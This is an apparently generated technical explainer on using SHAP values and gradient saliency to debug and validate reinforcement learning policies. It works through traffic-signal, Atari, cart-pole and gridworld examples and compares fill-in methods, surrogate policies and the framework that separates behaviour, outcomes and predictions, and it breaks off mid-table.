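# SHAP and Saliency Attributions for Debugging and Validating Reinforcement Learning Policies

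## Policies, Shapley values and saliency: what the methods compute

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why it acts as it does. Attribution methods partly explain a decision by scoring how much each quantity the agent observes influenced it. Two common families are SHAP, which divides credit among the inputs using a rule from game theory, and saliency methods, which measure how the network's output responds to changes in its input. Developers use the scores to find faults in an agent, and sometimes to argue that it has none.

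### A control loop

At a busy roundabout with traffic lights, detectors in the road register which lanes hold vehicles, a controller chooses which lights turn green, the traffic moves, and the cycle repeats. In *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control*, Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla (2019) trained an agent on real traffic data to control the lights at a roundabout with 11 phases, each a pattern of red and green lights.

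The detector readings at one moment form the *state* $s$, and each single reading is a *feature* $s_i$. Choosing a phase is an *action* $a$. The *policy* $\pi$ is the function from states to actions, or more often to action probabilities, so that $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of phase $a$ when the detectors read $s$. After every action the agent receives a reward $R$, here something like the average speed of the traffic. Training pushes the policy towards a high *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

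$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. The *value function* $v^\pi(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The Q-value $q^\pi(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

Some agents have a network that outputs action probabilities. A deep Q-network, or DQN, outputs estimated Q-values instead, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. An attribution explains one chosen network output, so a score for a Q-value measures something different from a score for an action probability, even when both come from the same agent.

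### Debugging and validation

Debugging starts from a failure and looks for its cause. Validation gathers evidence that a policy will work where it is going to run, and that it works for reasons that will still hold there. A policy's return alone is not enough for either.

One example of debugging comes from Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and picks up divers before the oxygen runs out. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) studied a DQN that scored about 5,000 points, where human experts score about 100,000. A developer can see from that gap that something is wrong, but not what. The paper grouped the network's internal activations into clusters, drew saliency maps for individual frames, and concluded that the agent sometimes treated divers as enemies and shot at them. The agent never collected more than two divers, so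 it never received the large bonus for surfacing with six. Shooting earns points immediately, whereas rescuing divers earns them only after a long wait, which gives the developer a specific problem to work on. The value estimates are better evidence than the saliency maps, in which the diver stood out in only some frames. The estimates did not rise when a diver was within reach or already on board.

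A high return is similarly limited as evidence for validation, because it shows only that the policy did well in the states it encountered. Suppose the roundabout controller also had a clock among its features, and queues formed at the same hours every day. A policy that had learned those hours would score as well as one that responds to the queues, until a road closure sent the traffic elsewhere. Return also doesn't depend on how the reward was earned. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Zahavy and colleagues found that an emulator bug let the ball pass through a tunnel that was not fully open. The network assigned those states values as high as the ones with a fully open tunnel.

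Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that users check a policy for properties besides performance, such as whether it takes an action they consider dangerous or enters certain regions of the state space. Attributions instead provide evidence about which features the policy's action depended on.

### The Shapley value

A vote illustrates the credit-sharing rule behind SHAP. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a parliament of 100 members in which parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can. The rule considers every order in which the parties could join a group one at a time. In each order, the credit goes to the party that turns a losing group into a winning one,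 which is always the second to join. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets one third of the credit, and C has as much power as A or B despite holding only 2 seats.

In general, a game has a set of players $F$ and a function $v$ that gives the payoff $v(K)$ of every coalition $K$ of players. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{K \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|K|!\,(|F|-|K|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K)\bigr)$$

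The bracketed term is what player $i$ adds by joining $K$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $K$ arrive before $i$. For party C, the coalitions {A} and {B} each have weight 1/6 and a gain of 1, while the empty coalition and {A, B} have a gain of 0, so the sum is again one third.

Four axioms single this formula out:

- *Efficiency*: the values of all players add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the payoff with everyone minus the payoff with no one.
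- *Linearity*: if a game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's value is the same weighted sum of its values in the two.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- *Nullity*: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

The nullity axiom is needed because splitting the payoff equally among all players would satisfy the other three axioms but give credit to a player who did nothing. Shapley's 1953 list had only three axioms because its efficiency axiom was stronger, as Sobolev explains in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. That axiom requires any group containing every player who affects the payoff to share exactly the group's payoff, which leaves nothing for players outside it.

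A Shapley explanation of a policy treats the features as the players and $\pi(s,a)$, the probability of the action being explained, as the payoff. Then $v(K)$ is the probability of that action when the agent observes only the features in $K$. If a controller picks a phase with probability 0.9 given all the detectors and 0.2 given none, the detectors' scores add up to 0.7. Some scores may be negative, for detectors whose readings made the phase less likely.

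### Filling in for unknown features

That definition has a gap, because a trained policy specifies what the agent does when it sees the whole state, but not what it would do if it saw only part of it. Beechey and colleagues show that the scores depend on how this gap is filled, using the example of an autonomous car that reaches a junction, reads a road sign giving the direction and distance of its destination, and turns right. They imagine two versions of the car. Agent A follows the direction when it can see it, and otherwise turns at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles", and turns at random only if it sees neither. The two behave identically when the full sign is visible, but for the choice of turning right, Agent A's scores are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, while Agent B's are 0.25 for each.

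The network needs a number in every input, so the analyst must therefore choose how to represent an unknown feature. Training a new policy on each subset of features takes a lot of computation, and the new policies may behave very differently from the one under study. Using a placeholder such as zero doesn't work well either, because zero means an empty lane to the roundabout controller, which was never trained to treat it as missing information. The usual solution is to fill in the unknown features with many plausible values, run the network on each, and average the outputs. The values come from *background data*, typically states recorded while the agent was running. There are two common ways to draw them.

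*Marginal fill-in* draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones:

$$v(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi\bigl((s_K, S_{\bar K}),\, a\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $s_K$ stands for the known values in the current state and $S_{\bar K}$ for values of the remaining features, taken from a random background state. *Conditional fill-in* uses only values that occur together with the known ones:

$$v(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S, a) \mid S_K = s_K\bigr]$$

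Marginal fill-in can create inputs that never occur. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person whose marital status is "never married" may receive the relationship "husband". Researchers call such inputs off-manifold because they lie away from the region that real data occupy. Training does not constrain the network to return sensible outputs for these inputs, but the outputs still go into the average.

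Conditional fill-in avoids this, but it can give credit to a feature that the function ignores. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$, which doesn't use its second input. Suppose the inputs are readings from two detectors in the same lane that always agree. Each reads 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, and both currently read 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two attributions must sum to 0.5. Marginal fill-in gives all of it to the first detector. Conditional fill-in gives 0.25 to each, because knowing either reading is enough to know the output.

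The choice between marginal and conditional scores depends on what the developer wants to know. For the suspected timetable policy, that is whether the network uses the clock, and a conditional score can't settle this if the clock and the queues vary together. If the network ignores the clock, the clock's marginal score should be zero. A large marginal score shows that the network responds to the clock, but part of that response may come from unrealistic inputs, such as rush-hour queues at three in the morning. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), marginal fill-in intervenes on the numbers that enter the model, not on the real-world quantities behind them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) similarly describes marginal methods as faithful to the model but not to the data distribution, and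 adds that conditional methods generally require a lot of computation.

Using the conditional distribution takes more computation because, with many features, hardly any background state matches the known values exactly, so a second model has to supply the missing ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) developed ways to learn this distribution, but any error in the second model affects the scores. People don't always prefer the more realistic variants. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts in high-stakes settings rated several Shapley variants and found that the clearest was the one that draws every unknown feature independently of all the others, which disrupts the relationships between features the most.

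*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP values with conditional expectations but estimates them by assuming independent features, which turns the calculation into marginal fill-in. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) points out that earlier researchers who ran the SHAP package on policies had adopted this assumption without stating it. Features of a moving system are rarely independent, so the assumption is worth checking in each application.

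Exact Shapley values are hard to compute under either fill-in because the number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. With 20 features, a single state already has more than a million coalitions. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to make this exponential growth manageable. In practice, the software either samples feature orders at random or uses KernelSHAP, which estimates all the scores at once with a weighted regression.

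### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency needs no coalitions and no background data. For one state it is the absolute partial derivative of the policy's output with respect to a feature, and for a set of $N$ states it is the average of those:

$$g_i(s) = \left|\frac{\partial \pi(s,a)}{\partial s_i}\right|, \qquad \bar g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_i\bigl(s^{(n)}\bigr)$$

The same recipe works for a Q-value or a value estimate. When the input is an image, every pixel gets a score and the result is a heat map. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) offers a plain reading of the derivative: it marks the pixels that need the least change to affect the Q-value. (Perturbation saliency, a close relative, blurs or masks part of the input and records how far the output moves.)

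In an early example, *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) presented saliency maps for the driving game Enduro. The network had two streams, one estimating how good a state is and the other how much each action improves on the state's average. The state stream's gradients were large along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and also on the score display. The action stream's gradients were small on an empty road and grew when a car was directly ahead. That fits the game, since steering hardly matters when no car is ahead. But a map that fits the game is weak evidence by itself. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) shows saliency maps from a shooting game that light up around the monster, and presents them as a sign of reasonable learning. A viewer who expects the monster to matter will find such a map convincing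 even if the agent's aim doesn't depend on the monster in the way the viewer supposes.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient and a Shapley value can rank the same features in opposite orders and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a simple controller sets the seconds of green light as $2x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ count the cars in two queues. The first queue averages 6 cars and has 6 now. The second averages 10 and has 30 now. The gradients are 2 and 0.5, which makes the first queue four times as important by that measure. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value as $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the weight times the distance from the average, which is 0 seconds for the first queue and 10 for the second. The gradients show that an extra car would change the output most in the first queue, while the SHAP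 values show that the second queue is why the light is now green for 10 seconds longer than average.

A SHAP value measures a feature's contribution relative to a baseline, which is the average output over the background data. A developer who replaces night-time background states with rush-hour ones will therefore get different scores from the same policy in the same state. Gradients have no baseline, but they depend on the units of the input. Measuring a queue in metres instead of cars changes its derivative, even though the controller behaves as before.

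Gradients also shrink when a policy gives one action a probability near 1. With two actions and a sigmoid output, the derivative of the probability $p$ with respect to the network's raw score is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the two actions are equally likely and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. A feature that determined the action can therefore have almost no gradient. One remedy is to explain the raw scores instead. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) reports sharper maps from raw scores than from probabilities, although its result is for perturbation saliency, not gradients.

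The scores described so far are *local*, meaning that each applies to a single state. A *global* score summarises many states. In a plain mean of Shapley values, positive and negative contributions cancel. In the linear controller, each feature's SHAP values average exactly zero over the background data, however large its weight. Developers therefore usually average the absolute values, which preserves the size of the influence but not its direction. The result also depends on which states are included, since a feature that is vital in rare emergencies will have a very low average score over ordinary traffic. *ReShap* (2026) computes a Shapley vector for every state it collects from the running policy, so the local scores remain available for inspection.

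### Where the methods come from and where they stand

Shapley published his solution for games between people in 1953. Wang and colleagues applied gradient saliency to game-playing agents in their 2016 dueling-network paper, which *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) credits with extending the technique from image classifiers to deep reinforcement learning. SHAP followed in 2017, and the 2019 roundabout study by Rizzo and colleagues was among its first uses on a policy. They estimated how each road detector affected the choice of phase and reported that the explanations made sense given traffic volumes and lane occupancy.

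Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, selected up to 2024, and sorted them by what they explain: a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Most attribution work explains single actions. Of the 54 works that explain an action by the importance of features, 32 use saliency maps and 13 use SHAP. Of the saliency works, 7 use gradients, 10 use perturbation and 15 use attention, in which the network itself contains a component that weights parts of the image. Only six works use SHAP to summarise a whole policy. Another 88 make the policy readable, either by learning one in the form of rules or a decision tree from the start, or by fitting a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original.

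Comparisons between methods are much scarcer. Of the 238 papers clearly within the field, 55 compare their explanations with those of another method, so a developer often has to choose between SHAP and a saliency map based on little more than what each one computes.

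## Cart-pole: dividing a push between pole angle and angular velocity

Cart-pole is a standard first exercise in reinforcement learning, and it is small enough for a reader to check every attribution by hand. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, the cart runs along a frictionless track, and the agent keeps the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. A common version comes with the Gymnasium software, and Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents it. The agent observes four features, in this order:

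- cart position $x$, which is zero at the centre of the track
- cart velocity $\dot x$
- pole angle $\theta$, in radians, positive when the pole leans right
- angular velocity $\dot\theta$, the speed at which the pole is turning

Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees (0.2095 radians), when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so the highest possible return is 500. The agent has only two actions, pushing the cart left or right, so it has to push even when the pole is perfectly balanced, and then push the other way to compensate.

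### One push, four contributions

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, trained several agents on cart-pole and reduced each to a linear rule with a method called SILVER, which a later part of this section describes. One agent learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities in small steps. Its rule is

$$f = -0.193x - 0.523\dot x - \theta - \dot\theta + 0.0014$$

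The policy pushes left if $f$ is above zero and right otherwise.

Suppose the pole leans right by 0.05 radians, about 3 degrees, but is swinging back to the left at 0.30 radians per second. The cart is 0.5 to the right of centre and moving right at 0.2. Suppose also that every feature averages zero over the background data, which is roughly true when the pole stays balanced near the centre. Each feature's SHAP value is then its weight times its current value.

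| Feature | Value | Size of gradient | Contribution to $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 0.5 | 0.193 | −0.0965 |
| Cart velocity | 0.2 | 0.523 | −0.1046 |
| Pole angle | 0.05 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Angular velocity | −0.30 | 1 | +0.30 |

The contributions and the constant add up to 0.0503, so the policy pushes left. The first three features all contribute towards a push to the right, but angular velocity outweighs them. This makes physical sense because the pole is already moving back towards upright, and a push to the left slows it before it tips over the other side.

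The angle and the angular velocity are equally important by gradient, but their contributions differ by a factor of six because the angle is small. The episode ends at 0.2095 radians, so under this rule the angle can never contribute more than about 0.21. Cart position has the smallest gradient of the four inputs but can contribute up to 0.46 near the edge of the track.

The ranking can easily reverse in another state. In *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), SHAP values showed that roll angle had the greatest influence on a policy that steers a bicycle. Roll angular velocity mattered a lot in some states, but in most it was close to zero and had little effect. A low average score for a velocity may therefore mean only that the agent keeps the system steady.

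The scores also depend on which output the developer explains. Suppose the output is the push itself, with 1 for left and 0 for right, and the background is a single state in which all four features are zero. In that state $f$ is 0.0014, so the policy pushes left, as it does in the actual state, and the four scores must add up to zero. Angular velocity gets 3/4 and each of the others gets −1/4, even though cart velocity contributes twice as much to $f$ as the angle does. If the constant were −0.0014, angular velocity would get 1 and the others 0. The background state is so close to the boundary that a constant too small to matter in the actual state changes every score, though it doesn't affect the features' contributions to $f$.

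A more mundane risk is attaching a score to the wrong feature. *SafeRL-Lite* (Mishra, Phung and colleagues, 2025) explains the Q-values of a DQN on a version of cart-pole that penalises cart speeds above 0.5. The mean SHAP values were 0.416 for pole angle, 0.312 for pole angular velocity, 0.192 for cart velocity and 0.065 for cart position. But the paper's plots over training label feature 0 as the pole angle and feature 1 as the angular velocity, while in Gymnasium's zero-based numbering those are cart position and cart velocity. The paper describes no reordering, so it is unclear whether the curve that comes to dominate belongs to the angle. A developer can quickly check for this error by changing only the angle in a state and seeing which input column changes.

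### When angle and angular velocity move together

For a linear rule, the result of marginal fill-in depends only on the background averages, so it doesn't matter whether two features vary together, but it does matter for a policy with a threshold. One constructed example is a policy that pushes right if $\theta + 0.5\dot\theta$ is above zero and left otherwise. Its background data contain two equally likely states, written as (angle, angular velocity). In (0.1, −0.4), the pole leans right and swings left, and the policy pushes left. In the mirror image, (−0.1, 0.4), the policy pushes right.

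The output to explain is the probability of pushing right in the first state, which is 0. The average over the background is 0.5, so the two scores must add up to −0.5. The payoffs of the four coalitions are:

| Known features | Marginal fill-in | Conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Angle | 0.5 | 0 |
| Angular velocity | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

With two features, the Shapley value of the angle is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

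$$\phi_\theta = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\theta) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\theta,\dot\theta) - v(\dot\theta)\bigr]$$

Marginal fill-in gives the angle 0 and angular velocity −0.5. Conditional fill-in gives each of them −0.25.

The two methods differ only in the row where just the angle is known. Marginal fill-in combines the angle 0.1 with both angular velocities, so it evaluates the policy at (0.1, 0.4), where the pole leans right and is falling further right. The policy pushes right in that state, which raises the average to 0.5, but the state never occurs in the background. Conditional fill-in uses only the angular velocity that occurs with an angle of 0.1.

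Neither pair of scores describes the rule well. The angle's marginal score is zero, yet the policy does use the angle. With the same angular velocity and an angle of 0.205 radians, just inside the limit, it would push right. A policy that looked only at angular velocity and pushed right whenever it was positive would get the same marginal scores. Conditional scores are even less specific here, because they depend only on what the policy does in the two states that occur. A policy that used only the angle and pushed right whenever the pole leaned left would also get −0.25 for each feature, although it would be useless for balancing. A developer who relies on marginal scores should therefore print some of the filled-in states and check whether the simulator ever produces anything like them.

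### The smallest change that flips the action

Another way to examine a decision is to find the smallest change to the state that would make the policy act differently. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes this change exactly for deterministic policies with discrete state variables. The distance between two states is the sum of the absolute differences in their numerical variables, plus one for each categorical variable that differs. For example, moving a taxi by one grid cell is a distance of 1, and so is changing its destination.

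The algorithm is a breadth-first search, which examines all the states at each distance before moving to the next. At each state it queries the policy. If the action is the same as in the original state, the search adds the state to what Elashkin and Grumberg call the robustness region and puts its neighbours in the queue. If the action differs, the search records the state as a counterfactual and does not continue beyond it. The recorded states at the shortest distance are the minimal counterfactuals. The search finds all of them, because every intermediate state on a shortest path to a minimal counterfactual must keep the original action; otherwise that state would be a nearer counterfactual. A shorter version stops after examining every state at the first distance where a counterfactual occurs.

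The main example is a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. A fully trained DQN chose to pick the passenger up when the taxi and passenger were on the same square. The region contained only 3 states, which differed only in destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one position changed the action, as it should. An untrained network in the same state drove into a wall, with a region of 9 states. In another state, where the taxi had to drive south, a half-trained network wrongly went north with a region of 1 state, while the fully trained one went south with a region of 125. A large region is therefore a good sign for some actions and a bad sign for others, and the developer has to know which to expect.

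Elashkin and Grumberg didn't test cart-pole, whose features are continuous, but for the linear rule the same question can be answered by division. In the worked state $f$ is 0.0503. Raising either the angle or the angular velocity by that amount flips the push, while cart velocity would have to rise by about 0.10 and cart position by 0.26. If the search changed features in steps of 0.01, six steps in either the angle or the angular velocity would be enough. The two features tie, as they did for the gradient, although their SHAP values were −0.05 and +0.30. The tie again depends on the chosen units.

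Like marginal fill-in, the search can query impossible states. For example, only 404 of the taxi's 500 states are reachable. The search has an advantage for debugging because it returns a concrete state, which the developer can feed to the policy. It also gives an error tolerance. In the worked state, an error of 0.0503 radians per second in the angular velocity is enough to reverse the push.

### A debugging session

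Mishra and colleagues write that their attribution plots can help developers "detect erratic behavior, justify policy shifts, or debug violations", but they don't show a repair, so the session below is a constructed example. It uses the PPO rule from above and a small-angle calculation with Gymnasium's default masses and force. In that calculation, one push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second.

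The angular velocity sensor has a fault that the developer doesn't know about. Its readings are alternately 0.8 too high and 0.8 too low. The pole starts upright and still, the push reverses direction at every step, and the pole falls on step 33.

The developer begins with an attribution trace, which in the usual form described by Saulières plots SHAP values for every state of an episode, with one curve per feature. A jump in a curve doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. Here the curve for angular velocity swings between about −0.8 and +1.1 in the first steps, while every other curve stays within ±0.21. Angular velocity seems to be the obvious cause of the problem.

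But a healthy controller looks similar. With perfect readings and the same start, the rule's first eight pushes are left, right, right, left, right, left, left, right. They reverse direction five times out of a possible seven, and angular velocity again has the largest swings, up to 0.29 either way. An agent with only two actions has to reverse often, and each push shifts the angular velocity by 0.29. So a developer can't tell the broken controller from the working one by the reversals or by which feature has the largest scores. The swings do differ in size, but the developer can only see this by comparing the trace with one from a healthy run.

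The trace does suggest checking the sensor. The developer clamps the cart and pole in place and records the sensor's output, which should be zero but alternates between +0.8 and −0.8. This shows that the sensor is faulty, but not that the fault makes the pole fall. The test would also reveal an error of 0.01, which the policy might tolerate.

To confirm the diagnosis, the developer replaces the faulty angular velocity with the correct one, which a simulator can supply, and leaves the policy, the starting state and the other three readings unchanged. If the pole now stays up for 500 steps, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests of the rule with ordinary readings, the faulty reading caused the fall. The reverse test is also worth running. Adding the same alternating error to a healthy controller should make the pole fall at the same point.

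The developer could average each angular velocity reading with the one before it. This cancels an alternating error exactly but adds half a step's delay, and it reduces the typical error from random noise by only about 30%. The developer could instead retrain the agent with the noisy sensor, so that it learns to rely less on angular velocity. A better return after retraining is poor evidence for the diagnosis, though, because the additional training may have fixed something else. To measure the effect of the extra training alone, the developer could train a second agent for just as long on clean readings and then test it with the same noisy sensor.

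The developer then compares attributions and returns from before and after the repair, using the same background data both times. The angular velocity curve should shrink to roughly its healthy range, but a smaller curve doesn't prove the repair worked. Deleting the angular velocity term from the rule would reduce its attribution to exactly zero, and the pole would then fall on the ninth step.

*Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito, 2026) describes a repair that went wrong in much the same way. One call to a language model proposed the weights of a linear policy, and a second call, the critic, revised them after reading records of the policy's episodes. In one cart-pole case, the critic attributed a failure in the worst episode to "toggled actions" and cut the weights on the pole angle. The mean return fell from 497.30 to 9.55. The original policy was already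 balancing the pole almost every time, so its reversals were probably normal. The critic worked from episode records rather than attributions, but someone reading the trace above could easily make the same mistake.

Abu Hara and colleagues call this pattern salience bias, in which the critic treats one vivid failure as typical of the policy. In a variant where the critic was shown the best, median and worst episodes, the bias accounted for 76.6% of the cart-pole revisions that made the policy worse. Their remedy includes showing the critic a typical episode and summary statistics, then running the original and revised policies and keeping the one with the higher return. On a related balancing task, a version that kept the better policy averaged a return of about 380, compared with about 141 for one that accepted every revision. A developer who edits a policy because of a SHAP plot can compare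 returns in the same way before keeping the edit.

It is not yet known whether attributions make repairs more likely. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark to measure this. An AI coding agent receives a deliberately broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method, which it may use as often as its budget allows, and submits a repair. The score is the repaired agent's performance. A control group gets no explanation method, which is important because a coding agent can also find faults by reading the source code. The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and traffic lights that oscillate to earn a reward, and cart-pole is a candidate for a simple baseline. Rachum and colleagues have published the design but no results yet. They cite an earlier benchmark of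 explanations for language models, ALMANACS, in which no method did better than having no explanation.

### From attributions to a readable policy

Instead of explaining the network one state at a time, a developer can replace it with a surrogate simple enough to read. SILVER, the source of the linear rule above, uses Shapley values to build one:

1. Run the trained agent for 100 episodes and record the states.
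2. Compute the Shapley value of every feature in every state, with conditional fill-in. Each state now has a vector of four scores.
3. Group the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions.
4. Find vectors about equally far from the centres of two clusters, and look up the states they came from.
5. Fit a linear boundary through those states.

The idea is that the policy is undecided in states midway between the clusters. Li and colleagues' published algorithm is partly unclear on this. It lists one midway point for each pair of actions, so only one for cart-pole, but fixing a linear boundary over four features takes at least four points.

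Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* that with more than two actions, a state may lie near several clusters at once, so distance no longer indicates which action it belongs to. They kept the midway points but labeled each one with the action the original policy takes there. For the game Ms. Pac-Man, which has 9 actions, this produced 36 points for fitting the surrogate.

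*ReShap* drops the midway points and fits a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to every state the policy visits and the action it takes there. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which features matter, so they don't affect the surrogate.

Both methods have published cart-pole boundaries for three training algorithms, and the table lists the weight that each boundary gives to every feature. (A2C, advantage actor-critic, trains a policy alongside an estimate of how good each state is.)

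| Agent | Method | Pole angle | Angular velocity | Cart position | Cart velocity | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | SILVER | −1.09 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.687 | −0.018 |
| DQN | ReShap | 3.97 | 2.62 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 0.594 |
| PPO | SILVER | −1 | −1 | −0.193 | −0.523 | 0.0014 |
| PPO | ReShap | 38.7 | 5.94 | 0.892 | 5.57 | 0.508 |
| A2C | SILVER | −1.09 | −1 | −0.4875 | −0.9811 | 0 |
| A2C | ReShap | 6.71 | 4.48 | 0.841 | 3.58 | −0.498 |

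The feature weights have opposite signs because a high value means a push to the left in SILVER and, evidently, a push to the right in ReShap. All three SILVER rules reached the maximum return of 500 over 10 episodes. *ReShap* ran both sets for 100 episodes and found their performance comparable.

The rules differ more than their returns do. SILVER's PPO rule weights the angle and angular velocity equally, while ReShap's gives the angle 6.5 times as much weight as angular velocity. In the worked state from the start of this section, ReShap's PPO rule gives +1.94 for the angle and −1.78 for angular velocity. The total, including the constant, is about 2.2, so the rule pushes right, while SILVER's pushes left. Angular velocity therefore decides the push in one PPO surrogate but not in another that balances about as well. The SILVER rules printed in *ReShap* match Li and colleagues' published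 coefficients digit for digit, so the two PPO rules probably describe different trained networks. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the method from that of the network.

A return of 500 is also weak evidence that a surrogate reproduces its network, because good linear rules for cart-pole are easy to find. Abu Hara and colleagues' language model found a linear policy that reached 500 in each of ten runs, with no network to imitate. A more direct measure is agreement, the share of states in which the surrogate and the network choose the same action.

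A surrogate that agrees with the original policy more often can still earn a lower return, as *ReShap* found on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings and four engine commands. The original policy was a DQN. A decision tree agreed with it in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4%. A likely reason is that agreement counts every state equally, though a single wrong command near the ground can ruin a landing. Mistakes also take the surrogate into states that the original never visited, so the training record has no examples of them.

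The paper concludes that return should be the primary measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to run the surrogate in place of the network, but agreement seems more important for debugging. A surrogate that gets twice the original's return can't be making all of the mistakes the developer is looking for. It would be more useful to measure agreement separately in the episodes where the original fails.

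High agreement between a surrogate and a policy can also be uninformative. The A2C agent in Ms. Pac-Man took action 8 at every step, so any surrogate matches it perfectly. Its SHAP values were close to zero for all features. These values do reveal a serious fault, which is that the policy ignores the screen, but counting the actions would have revealed it sooner.

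## Gridworld and noughts and crosses: which question a Shapley value answers

The contributions calculated for cart-pole's linear rule explain which way the agent pushes. The SHAP scores that Mishra and colleagues published for the same task explain Q-values, which are estimates of return. A feature can have a large score in one and a score of zero in the other, even though both look like rankings of what matters to the agent. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues addressed this problem with a framework called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). They argued that earlier researchers had applied SHAP to policies and value functions without working out what the scores meant.

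### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The 2025 version of the framework, also by Beechey and colleagues, separates three things a developer might want to explain. *Behaviour* is the action the agent chooses. *Outcomes* are the results of its actions, which the framework measures by expected return. *Predictions* are estimates of that return by the agent or someone watching it.

All three use the same Shapley formula and the same axioms. They differ in the characteristic function, which is the rule that gives each coalition of known features its payoff. For behaviour, the payoff is the probability of action $a$ under conditional fill-in:

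$$v_{\text{beh}}(K) = \pi_K(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a) \mid S_K = s_K\bigr]$$

The average covers the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the policy visits them.

For outcomes, the payoff is the return the agent would actually collect if it had to act on partial information:

$$v_{\text{out}}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t \mid S_t = s\bigr], \qquad \mu(s',a) = \begin{cases} \pi_K(s,a) & \text{if } s' = s \\ \pi(s',a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

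The modified policy $\mu$ uses the averaged probabilities in state $s$ and the original policy in every other state. The return can therefore change only if the missing information changes what the agent does in $s$.

For predictions, the payoff is an average of the value estimate $\hat v$:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat v(S) \mid S_K = s_K\bigr]$$

Here the agent still sees every feature, so its actions never change. The formula gives the best guess someone could make of the estimate if they knew only the features in $K$.

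Beechey and colleagues use these definitions to sort the earlier work. Three studies, on power systems and traffic lights, applied SHAP to a value function, so their scores explain predictions. Seven others applied it to the action that a policy outputs, which explains behaviour if the action is a quantity such as a steering angle. This doesn't work when the policy chooses from a list, because the calculation averages the actions. If a traffic controller picks phase 3 in one state and phase 7 in another, the average is phase 5, which may be unrelated to either. Rizzo and colleagues avoided this at their roundabout by explaining action probabilities, but they left the background distribution unspecified. None of these studies explained outcomes. The review doesn't show that any particular study reached a false conclusion, so the argument that these explanations are confused with one another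 rests mainly on examples where explaining behaviour, outcomes and predictions gives different results.

### Going north in a gridworld

The 2023 paper's first example is a grid two squares wide and three high. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares and observes its coordinates $x$ and $y$. Every move gives a reward of −1, and reaching either top square gives +10 and ends the episode. The best action is north in every state, and the table shows the return from going north and then acting optimally.

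| | $x = 1$ | $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y = 3$ | goal | goal |
| $y = 2$ | state 3: 9 | state 4: 9 |
| $y = 1$ | state 1: 8 | state 2: 8 |

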